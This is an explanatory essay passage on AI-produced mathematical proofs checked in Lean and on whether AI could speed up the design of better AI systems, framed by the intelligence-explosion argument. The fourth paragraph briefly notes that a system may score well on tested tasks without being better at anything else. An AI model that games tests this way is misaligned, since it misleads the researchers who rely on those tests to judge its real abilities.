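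People may become the slowest part of the process. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean because his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need nearly 14 years to read it. Alpöge says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the result a day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Machines could use such a theorem in further proofs before people understand why it is true.

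### Which kind of problem a better mind is

The most important hard problem for the argument about an intelligence explosion is designing a better AI system. A blind search would be hopeless, because sixty yes-or-no design decisions would give more than a billion billion possible systems, and testing each would mean training it. But AI researchers have clues to guide them. During training, a computer works out for each of the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. This is why training works even though the number of possible networks is astronomically large.

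Some AI research can be checked much as a proof can. If a programmer rewrites part of an AI system to run faster, a computer can check within minutes that it gives the same answers and measure the time saved. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks AI research still has many easy gains for a system that is enormously persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. AI showed both strengths in mathematics in 2026. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also considers the possibility that such abilities don't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

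The time it takes to "definitely test" something varies widely, however. Turning the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours, while a large training run can last three months. A test can also mislead, because a system may score well on the tested tasks without being better at anything else. In Epoch AI's test, which required experiments to find a better training method, the models that had not seen the human method fell far short of it.

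Designing a better mind is therefore mostly an experimental problem, but one where researchers can learn unusually quickly, because they can run hundreds of small tests at once and record every number inside the system while it runs. They now use only a tiny part of that record, so a better mind could learn much more from the same data, as the physicists in Yudkowsky's story did. It would still have to wait for the experiments to finish.
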